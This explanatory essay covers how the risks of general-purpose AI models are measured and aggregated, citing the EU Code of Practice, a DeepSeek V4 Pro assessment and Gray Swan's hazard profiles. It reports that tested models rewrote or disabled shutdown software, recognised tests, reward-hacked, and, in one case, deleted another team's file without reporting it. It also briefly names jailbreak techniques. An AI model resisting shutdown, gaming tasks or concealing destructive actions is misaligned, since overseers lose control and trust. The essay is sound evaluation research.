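# Measuring the risks of general-purpose AI models across tasks, modalities and applications

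## What a risk metric is, and why models with many uses are hard to measure

A general-purpose AI model performs many distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, many of which also handle images, audio or video. The EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, defines the term similarly. In the European Commission's wording, such a model displays "significant generality" and can go into "a variety of downstream systems or applications".

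A risk metric is a number or grade that people produce by a stated procedure and use as evidence about risk. Examples include the share of dangerous requests that a model declines and a grade of "high" for its skill at cyberattacks. Three questions about such metrics matter especially for general-purpose models. How do evaluators divide up the risks of a model that has no single purpose? Which metrics stay stable when the task, scoring method, type of input or surrounding software changes? And when thousands of products share one model, how does that affect the way harms are counted and the way they spread?

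### One intended use, or thousands

A glucose meter measures blood sugar. Its maker states who should use it and for what, so a tester can list the ways a wrong reading might hurt the user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its oversight of medical devices on this kind of statement of intended use and on the device's technology.

General-purpose models fit the scheme badly. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, pointed out that developers typically do not create these models for one product, and that the companies adapting them are usually not the ones that made them. A tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image could share its underlying model with a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. If a device's intended use has no clear limit, the agency may struggle even to put it in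 a risk class. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, lists further difficulties that the agency has since raised: users can type anything, outputs vary, and a change to a prompt or a guardrail can alter the device.

### Likelihood, severity, exposure

Risk is the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) defines it in almost exactly this way, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to product-safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that guide to AI.

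The word "combined" leaves a good deal open. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the idea into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death both come to 0.001 expected deaths, yet few people would treat them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number could not capture risk, so they preferred to keep the full curve, which gives the probability that damage will exceed each level.

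They also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little in a liner. Touzet and colleagues argue that an AI model's capabilities are hazards, so a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate.

Critics of a well-known reactor safety study objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis omits some. Kaplan and Garrick replied in 1981 that the analyst can add a category for "everything else" and estimate its probability from experience, and that the alternatives to reactors also have unlisted scenarios. Both replies are fair, but the objection is stronger for a model with open-ended uses than for a reactor, which has one purpose, because the model's "everything else" category may well be the largest on the list.

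Estimating real-world harm from a test result also requires exposure, the number of occasions on which that harm could occur, such as the relevant conversations in a year. Suppose one model serves a tutoring site, a coding tool and a health adviser, and in each, 1 answer in 200 contains a confident falsehood, which AI developers call a hallucination. The usage figures here are invented.

| Use | Answers a year | False answers | What tends to follow |
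|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 10 million | 50,000 | A pupil learns a wrong date until a teacher or textbook corrects it |
| Coding | 4 million | 20,000 | Most faults stop the program from running; a few leave a security hole that nobody notices |
| Health advice | 200,000 | 1,000 | Someone takes a wrong dose and has no way to check it |

The behaviour and its 0.5% rate are the same in every row. Exposure differs fifty-fold between the top and bottom rows, and the row with higher exposure has lower severity.

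Risk also varies within a single row. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy but suggests grading such uses by how independently the software acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that in the agency's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising on insulin adjustments ranks high, though both only provide information. Functions for patients may rank higher than functions for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output.

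Behavior that is desirable in one use of a model can be harmful in another. If a model refuses to state the lethal dose of a painkiller, a pharmacology student loses a few minutes, but the consequences could be far worse for a parent whose child has just swallowed the tablets. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that capability can also help or harm, because the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful to someone planning harm.

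### Four things one can measure

"The model's risk" can therefore refer to four different objects.

The narrowest thing to assess is the model itself, the program that turns inputs into outputs. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities developed from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes the model from an AI system, which adds components such as a user interface or content filters. A system may also include a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls.

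Some systems, such as chatbots, stay general. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from relatively narrow end-use applications, such as a tool that only summarises medical notes. Such an application has particular users and a particular purpose, so an evaluator can say with some confidence what a bad output would do. The broadest thing to measure is the whole population of uses, which includes every conversation and automated task in every application that runs on the model. Researchers can't test all of these uses directly, so they have to estimate from samples of usage.

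Findings about one object of measurement do not automatically apply to another. A model that writes out weapon instructions when tested alone may be deployed with a filter that blocks them. Another model may show no problems in conversation but do damage once a scaffold gives it access to someone's email.

In its discussion paper, the FDA favors evaluating the final device "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. That seems right for a device regulator, but a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot wait for applications that do not yet exist, and a clean result for one device does not show how many other products share a fault. Barrett and colleagues put the main burden on the model's developer for related reasons. They treat scale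 and reach as sources of risk in themselves, because so many systems depend on a few core models.

### Benchmarks, scorers and rates

Many published safety figures come from a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with a procedure for scoring the model's responses. For example, if a benchmark contains 100 requests for harmful help, an evaluator sends each one to the model, and a scorer classifies the replies. The scorer consists of a judge plus its instructions, scale and threshold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for set phrases, or another language model.

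The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A high rate is good if the requests are harmful but bad if they are harmless. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs that produce a response the scorer classes as harmful. Adversarial inputs are designed to get past the model's safeguards, for instance by encoding the request or by adding an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's". The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a rambling, useless reply may be neither a refusal nor harmful.

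Neither rate is a probability of harm. Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief about what will happen. Forty successful attacks in 100 attempts is a frequency. To estimate the probability that somebody is harmed, an analyst also needs to know how many people try such attacks, whether the model's answers work, and what else could prevent the harm.

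Even as a frequency, the figure can be unreliable. A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or changes incidental conditions. Chance alone limits reliability. If the 100 requests are a random sample of a larger pool, a score of 40% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 50%. Yu and colleagues add that scores often change with the random seed, the phrasing of the prompt or the version of the judge.

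Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a response counts as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply that definition almost perfectly reliably, but the score would have nothing to do with safety, however large the sample.

In 2025 *The Singapore Consensus* judged that AI risk measurement generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. It found that benchmarks and audits often had weak internal validity (the score may reflect test-taking artefacts instead of ability), weak external validity (the result may not hold in real use) and weak construct validity (the test may not measure the intended concept), above all for abstract concepts such as deception. It also warned against adopting insurance methods wholesale, because they suit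 losses with a price and can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. These are expert judgements, not experimental results, but the contributors included staff of the companies and government institutes that run such tests.

### From a concept to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science to help locate the fault when a metric goes wrong. The background concept is the broad range of meanings a word can have. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with observable signs that can be counted. The instrument consists of what is used to count those signs, including annotators, guidelines, classifiers and rules for adding up the results. The measurement is the resulting number.

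They complain that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level straight to the third. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves what counts as one, including whether a true generalisation does. If the definition is explicit, people without technical training can debate whether it is right, and specialists can separately debate whether the instrument matches it.

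An evaluator has to make several decisions before measuring "privacy harm". One is which background concept of privacy to use, and *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) describes three rival ideas. In the oldest, privacy is concealment, and a leak of private data violates it. Under contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed, no data are private in themselves, and a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context. The third concerns the consequences for the person, such as discrimination or manipulation. The choice affects what an evaluator will find. Participants in that study expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping and manipulation, but they had a much weaker sense that such data were private, so a metric for leaked secrets could miss the harms that worried them.

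Suppose the evaluator picks contextual integrity. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes its norms as depending on the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns and the terms on which it is shared. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a suitable example, in which an assistant with long-term memory uses something personal while drafting an email to the user's colleague. A systematized concept might then read: the user mentions a health detail when asking for personal advice, and the assistant includes it in a message to a work contact without being asked to. The observable sign is the number of such details per message.

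This definition leaves out a lot, including another privacy concern, the verbatim reproduction of training data. What counts as reproduction is also disputed. Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens (word fragments) of copied text should count or only 50, and whether a translation counts.

The instrument could be a set of 200 invented users who each ask the assistant to write a work email, with a health disclosure from each user stored in its memory. A scorer that searches for the word "cancer" will miss "my treatment on Thursdays". A language-model judge may catch the phrase, but its instructions must specify whether a hint counts as revealing health information. If the scorer finds health information in 12 of the 200 emails, the measurement is 6%.

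Wallach and colleagues call the next step interrogation, and they list seven kinds of evidence about validity. An evaluator might check that a second, already validated instrument gives similar figures (convergent validity), that the score doesn't just reflect the length of the emails (discriminant validity), and that it predicts something outside the test, such as user complaints (predictive validity). The consequences of using the metric also matter. If the developer reduces the 6% to zero by training the assistant never to mention health at work, users can no longer get help telling a manager about a disability.

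Wallach and colleagues anticipate the reply that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They answer that this is no longer enough now that models are more widely deployed, and that explicit definitions make it easier to see when two scores are comparable. They support their case with worked examples, but report no trial in which evaluators who followed the framework produced better metrics than evaluators who did not. The framework is still hard to fault as a way of finding differences between a concept and the number used to measure it. The 6% also differs from the risk it is meant to measure, because it is a rate for one assistant under one definition of privacy. An estimate of risk would also need the exposure, which is how often people with such a history ask for work emails, and the severity, which could be a moment's embarrassment or a lost job. Another product built on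 the same model, but with no memory between conversations, would have no earlier disclosure to carry into the email.

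## How published assessments divide up one model's risks

Assessing a whole general-purpose model takes dozens of measurements like the 6% in the email example, and the evaluator must first decide which risks to measure. Most published assessments divide the work by hazard, by layer or by application.

### Hazards, layers and applications

Some assessments divide a model's risks by hazard, meaning the kind of disaster that could result. The usual categories are help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and loss of control, which means a model acting against the wishes of those responsible for it, for instance by resisting shutdown. Developers mostly divide risks this way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes tests for weapons-related knowledge, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous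 behaviour. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve developers' policies. Their common elements include capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards.

Some assessments divide risks by layer, following a single harm outwards from the model. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on society. For false health information, an evaluator would count false answers at the first layer, check whether people believe them and act on them at the second, and look for changes in, say, vaccination rates at the third. Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the tests that existed in 2023 and found that most stopped at the first layer and few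 covered anything except text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar division, with separate headings for system evaluations, system safety assessment and downstream impact. It also has a heading for loss of control, which is a hazard rather than a layer.

Assessors who divide a model's risks by application start with a use, such as screening loan applicants, and ask who could suffer and which of their rights are at stake.

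These schemes cut across one another. Suppose a model writes phishing emails. The hazard is cyberattack, or perhaps manipulation. The test belongs to the capability layer if a judge grades the emails, and to the interaction layer if volunteers receive them and some click on the link. The application might be a marketing tool whose makers never considered fraud. An evaluator who sorts tests by hazard alone can cover every hazard on the list without observing how people respond to the model's output.

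### What EU law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely through the products built on them. The number of users is one of the criteria for designating such a model. The article requires providers to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. It doesn't specify how to do the assessment, but the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. The Code is voluntary, but providers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

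The chapter's procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The provider identifies systemic risks. It has to consider public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it must always include four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk it writes scenarios that describe how the harm might come about.
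3. It evaluates the model, in whichever modalities matter for the risk, and combines the results with other information to estimate the probability and severity of harm. (A later section covers the scenario probabilities.)
4. It compares the result with acceptance tiers that it has defined in advance. A tier must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities, though it can also use other metrics. At least one tier has to lie above the model's present level, and the provider must leave a safety margin.
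5. After release it monitors the model and updates the assessment.

At the fourth step, the provider must define tiers for the four named risks, but it may use a different criterion for any other risk, such as discrimination, if tiers don't suit. So the Code covers a wide range of risks at the first step but requires the most rigour for only those four. Each provider also sets its own tiers, so two companies can both report an "acceptable" cyber risk and mean different things by it.

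METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, with headings for evaluation standards, post-market monitoring and independent external assessors.

The Article 55 duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Some of the arrangements for carrying them out are still provisional in late 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a July workshop where the Commission's AI Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualifications and independence. The AI Office proposed that evaluators be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, but warns that its views may change. A second workshop, in January 2027, will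 consider "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists the open questions, including what these evaluators may publish and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact it.

### Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese language model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it and alter it. DeepSeek released version 0813 in August 2026 and paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, is a good example of an assessment that divides a model's risks by hazard.

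Concordia chose five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the Code's list, except that Concordia separates chemical and biological risks and leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons. A year earlier, Concordia's public monitoring platform, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered only four areas and did not include manipulation.

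Concordia ran 36 evaluations across the five areas. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), 16 measured capability (what the model can do), 13 measured propensity (what it tends to do) and 7 measured resistance to attack. The testers ran the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor and three rivals: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. They also checked the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a capability task or found an unintended shortcut, since any of these would distort a score.

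The capability results were mixed. The model can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting. Le Monde Informatique adds that these biology results don't show that the model can help with every stage of making a weapon. The model knows a good deal about chemistry but performs worse than the best of the comparison group.

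In the propensity tests' shutdown scenario, the model rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In the attack tests, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when attackers adapted their adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks, to the model's responses. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

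From these results, Concordia concluded that the model's dangerous capabilities are below those of the best proprietary and the best open-weight models in all five areas. It also concluded that the model's safety has improved a lot since April, but that its weak resistance to attack still creates risk wherever people run it without guardrails. Frontier Model Forum calls the capability comparison a relative capability assessment, in which an evaluator infers something about a new model's risk by comparing its scores with those of models already tested. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the April version and estimated that its overall capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier.

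A relative verdict is easy to produce and fairly robust, because a flaw in a benchmark tends to affect every model tested on it. But it is reassuring only if the risk from the comparison models is acceptable and people will use the new model under similar conditions. The second condition fails here because OpenAI can monitor how customers use GPT 5.6 Sol and cut them off, while DeepSeek can't do that to someone who has downloaded the weights. Concordia acknowledges that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk. The Code's tiers would avoid part of the problem, since they don't shift when rival models improve.

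Concordia also found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, and it advises caution with the result. Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 tests of how a related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that this model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The similarity between this 39% and Concordia's 40% means little, because the models and tests differ. The drop from 39% to 2% is more informative, because people will run a model with many different instructions, and no single figure can describe how often it resists shutdown under all of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

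DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance regardless of the outcome, and gave DeepSeek no right to review or veto the findings. An evaluator may still hope for repeat business. However, the findings about safeguards were unflattering, and they agree with an earlier stress test by the US research group FAR.AI, which found the model's built-in safeguards brittle (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

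Testing only text left no gap in this case. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists text as the model's only input and output. However, Concordia tested the model through an API, the interface by which software sends prompts to a hosted model, so it did not retrain the weights, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can do. The five areas also leave out harms such as a wrong drug dose, a biased hiring recommendation or a leaked medical history. A hospital choosing a model would learn next to nothing from the report about how well it summarises patient notes, though it would learn something about the chance of a terrorist misusing it.

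### A profile for each model

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a profile of scores for each model instead of an overall verdict. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, sorted into nine risk areas. Four areas count as catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias. This list is wider than Concordia's. Concordia also ranks cyber offence among its most serious hazards, whereas Gray Swan puts security under general risks.

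Three of the profiles from November 2026 begin like this:

| Model | Chemical safeguards: chance of a break within one attempt | Biological safeguards: chance of a break within one attempt | Reward hacking: share of runs in which the agent cheated | Results in the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

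Averaging across a row would not give a meaningful number, even though every entry is a percentage and lower is better in every column. The first two columns assume an attacker who wants help with a weapon, and give the chance that one attempt succeeds. The reward-hacking column involves no attacker and gives the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent took a forbidden shortcut, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

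The trouble goes beyond the strangeness of adding the two together. "Within one attempt" is a choice, and the average depends on it. Take two invented models. Model A's safeguards break in 2% of attempts and it cheats in 10% of runs. Model B's safeguards break in 6% of attempts and it cheats in 5% of runs. On a plain average B looks slightly safer, at 5.5% against 6%. Now suppose that the evaluator reports the chance of at least one break in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is

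1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which comes to about 18% for A and 46% for B. The averages are now 14% and 26%, and A looks much safer. Neither model has changed. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and because some requests are easier to get through than others, but the ranking is just as fragile without that assumption.

Attack success rates can differ widely depending on whether they are counted per attempt or per person. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages that tried to break models' safeguards. Of these attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but 1,179 participants, about 26%, managed at least one break. The rate per attempt shows how often an attack works, while the rate per person is a better guide to how many determined people would eventually get through.

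Coverage of an assessment can also misstate what its percentages measure. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With 25 scenarios, the smallest possible share above zero is 4%, so the 0.8% must be a share of runs, which is how Gray Swan labels it.

The profiles are also incomplete. The chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models, but the reward-hacking benchmark covers only 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8, so comparing their averages would mean comparing scores on different tests. The headline columns don't separate text attacks from image or audio attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but also makes it hard for outsiders to check what a column measures.

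A profile is still probably the most honest way to publish these numbers, because it lets readers decide which columns matter to them. A company building a coding agent, for example, will care a lot about the third column and perhaps hardly at all about the first. The next section discusses how to combine the columns and whether to go by the average or the worst.

### Starting from the people affected

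*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) adapts the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should judge a risk by its scale (how severe the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can repair the harm). The framework adds likelihood to these criteria. An evaluator first picks a use of the model and the tasks within it that could affect people's rights, then designs metrics for those tasks, and finally interprets the results for each right separately.

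Raman and colleagues' case study is headline writing in political journalism. Newsrooms already use language models for this, and many readers see only the headline. Five models wrote headlines for articles from 14 news organisations about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers sorted the headlines into those that explicitly called the claim false, those that discredited it indirectly, and those that failed to correct it. They also counted how often headlines that failed to correct the claim named the group under attack, as a sign of who would bear the harm.

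Overall, 18.5% of the headlines failed to correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest failure rate, at 13.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 24.8%. But when Claude failed, it named the ethnic group in 72.8% of cases, more often than any other model. Raman and colleagues infer that Claude reduces the likelihood of harm but increases its scope.

That inference is shaky because the 72.8% is a share of Claude's failures, which were few. About 10% of all Claude's headlines were uncorrected and also named the group. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of naming the group, at 51.9%. If Llama's rate was at least that high, then at least 13% of its headlines had both faults, and a Haitian reader would see more of them from Llama than from Claude. The scoring also adds noise. A keyword search assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators about 79% of the time, which is rather imprecise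 for measuring an 11-point gap between the best and worst models.

The last step, turning numbers into a judgement about rights, depends on discretion. Raman and colleagues rate likelihood as medium for access to information, based on the 18.5% figure. They rate it as high for freedom of thought, although the models significantly exaggerated an article's political slant in only 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Their reason is that the models also mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. But the main text sets no cut-off between "medium" and "high", so another evaluator could defend different grades from the same data.

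The framework can identify harms that a list of hazards would miss, such as a headline that repeats a slur about a minority. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks would not detect this, and a general test of truthfulness would probably not record whom the falsehood hurts. The framework also excludes remediability from the model's score because it depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newsroom with careful editors can correct a headline that an automated feed would publish. The study covers only one task, one event, one language and text, and Raman and colleagues say that the metrics may not transfer to medicine, law or education without substantial changes. They describe the narrow scope as deliberate, since a company needs conclusions about its own product. A developer whose model runs in thousands of products would need thousands of such studies, or a defensible way to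 choose which few to carry out.

### A few severe hazards, or wide coverage

There is a good argument for spending most of the effort on a few severe hazards. Help with a biological weapon could cause far more deaths than any number of bad headlines, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Testing for these hazards also requires scarce specialists. Concordia needed 36 evaluations to cover five areas and still left important questions open, so spreading the same effort over fifty areas would produce many scores that nobody could interpret. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation take on the assessments for which it has the most information and ability. A newspaper can check its own headlines, but someone else has to test whether the model that writes them would help a person culture a pathogen.

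One argument for wide coverage is that short lists leave out some serious harms. Barrett and colleagues want developers to consider impacts on individuals, groups and society, and their factors that could make a harm severe or catastrophic include correlated bias and damage to democratic processes as well as weapons. A minor error can become severe when it is repeated across products, and an assessment limited to spectacular hazards will miss harms of this kind. Short lists also reflect what people were worried about when they wrote them, as Concordia's addition of manipulation between 2025 and 2026 suggests. Readers can also easily mistake a good result on five hazards for evidence that the model is safe overall.

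The case for depth seems stronger as advice about where to spend testing money, and the case for breadth as advice about what to write down, so the two are compatible. The Code of Practice already partly combines them, with its broad search for risks and its strict tiers for four. Barrett and colleagues go further and ask developers to keep tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, and to document the ones they decide not to measure. Publishing a list of untested uses and modalities takes little work. From a line or two in the DeepSeek assessment, the hospital would have learned that nobody had checked the model on patient notes.

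## Combining many uses into one figure

A company choosing one model for all its products, or a regulator setting a limit, has to weigh the columns of a profile like Gray Swan's against each other. The usual starting point is to add up the harm expected from each use.

### Exposure, chance and severity

The total expected harm *H* over a year is a sum over uses:

H = Σ *N*ᵤ × *p*ᵤ × *s*ᵤ

Here *N*ᵤ is the exposure, or how many times people put the model to use *u*, *p*ᵤ is the chance that one such occasion ends in harm, and *s*ᵤ is the severity of that harm on some common scale. Banerjee and Raju (2026) define risk in nearly the same way in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring deployed AI systems. They sum each possible outcome's loss times its probability, and stress that the risk changes with the users and the setting. The sum is a version of "probability times consequence", so Kaplan and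 Garrick's objection applies to it too.

No one person is likely to know all three terms. A company that hosts a model can count requests, but it may not know whether a question about ibuprofen comes from a nurse, a parent or a novelist. The maker of a downstream application knows what the product is for but sees only its own traffic, and nobody sees all the traffic of a model that people can download. (A later section covers usage data.)

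The chance of harm is harder to know, because a benchmark rate reflects only the model's contribution to it. The application's maker can observe the people and checks around the model better than the model's developer can. A doctor can describe how severe the effects of a wrong insulin dose are, but deciding how many failed history exams are as bad as one such dose is a value judgement that medical training doesn't settle.

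Yu and colleagues give an example with actual numbers, an estimate of what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply five factors:

- In a benchmark, 0.6% of jailbreak attempts to get copyrighted text from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, succeeded.
- About 1% of real queries follow a known jailbreak pattern.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements reach court, judging by 3,944 US federal lawsuits a year against some 2 million takedown notices.
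- The platform's users send about 3.65 million queries a year.
- A typical damages award is $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000 and offer only as an order of magnitude. They had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright, so they used the share of all jailbreaks, which probably makes the result too high.

The award figure may push the result much further in the other direction. The $31,591 comes from averaging the logarithms of past awards, so it is a typical award, not the mean award the formula requires. Awards vary so widely that an award two standard deviations above the typical one, on the logarithmic scale, is about $2.9 million. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean award is roughly 13 times the typical one, and the expected liability rises from $14,000 to about $180,000, most of it from a few very large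 awards.

### When a change of users reverses the ranking

Take two invented models, and for now treat every harm as equally severe. Per 10,000 requests, model A causes 1 harm in tutoring and 40 in health advice. Model B causes 10 in each. If 90% of a company's traffic is tutoring and the rest is health advice, the expected harms per 10,000 requests are:

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9

B: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10

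A looks about twice as safe. If the traffic is half tutoring and half health advice, A's figure rises to 20.5 and B's stays at 10, so B looks about twice as safe even though neither model has changed. B looks safer once health advice passes 23% of the traffic, so a company that chose A for a homework app could end up with the more harmful model because its users started asking about their medication.

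Weighting harms by severity can also reverse the ranking. With tutoring at its original 90% share of use, B becomes the better choice if a harm in health advice is considered more than 2.7 times as bad as one in tutoring. Most people would put that ratio far higher, so A's lead depended mainly on the assumption that harms in both uses were equally severe.

If one model is at least as good as another in every use, it can't rank lower overall, however the uses are weighted by traffic and severity. This is worth checking before arguing about weights.

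### Averages, worst cases and geometric means

An evaluator who takes a plain average across uses may seem to have avoided choosing weights, but a plain average gives every use the same exposure and the same severity. For A and B, it is the half-and-half case. Other ways of combining the same four numbers give different answers:

| Method | Model A | Model B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted 90% to tutoring | 4.9 | 10 | The high rate that A's few health users face |
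| Plain average | 20.5 | 10 | How often people put the model to each use |
| Worst use | 40 | 10 | Every other use, and how rare the worst one is |
| Geometric mean | 6.3 | 10 | A high rate in one use, if the rate in another is close to zero |
| Uncombined profile | 1 and 40 | 10 and 10 | No rates, but it gives no overall order |

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model*, give a formula for the worst case. If *P*ₜ is a model's average performance on task *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-task risk is

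R★ = maxₜ (1 − *P*ₜ) = 1 − minₜ *P*ₜ

Liu and Zhang gave models the same images with four tasks: answer a question about the image, write a caption, propose a question, and check whether a given answer is right. GPT-4.1 and VL-Rethinker had almost identical averages, 88.61% and 88.66%, but their worst-task risks were 22.58% and 16.45%, where "risk" means poor performance and not harm. GPT-4.1 did worst at answering questions and VL-Rethinker at proposing them. The averages don't show this difference, which would matter to someone building a question-answering product.

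When the combined figure is the worst risk score on any task, adding a task can raise it but never lower it, so an evaluator who tests a model on fifty tasks will tend to report a higher risk than one who tests it on five. Noise also inflates the figure, because the worst of many noisy scores is often the one that chance raised the most.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard published in September 2026. It grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the four named risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Readers can switch between an average and a worst-case view to see how much the choice matters. The pipeline presents each item in its published form, in several rewordings, and inside a realistic scenario with invented documents and a conversation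 history. The published form doesn't count towards the grade, because models may have seen it in training.

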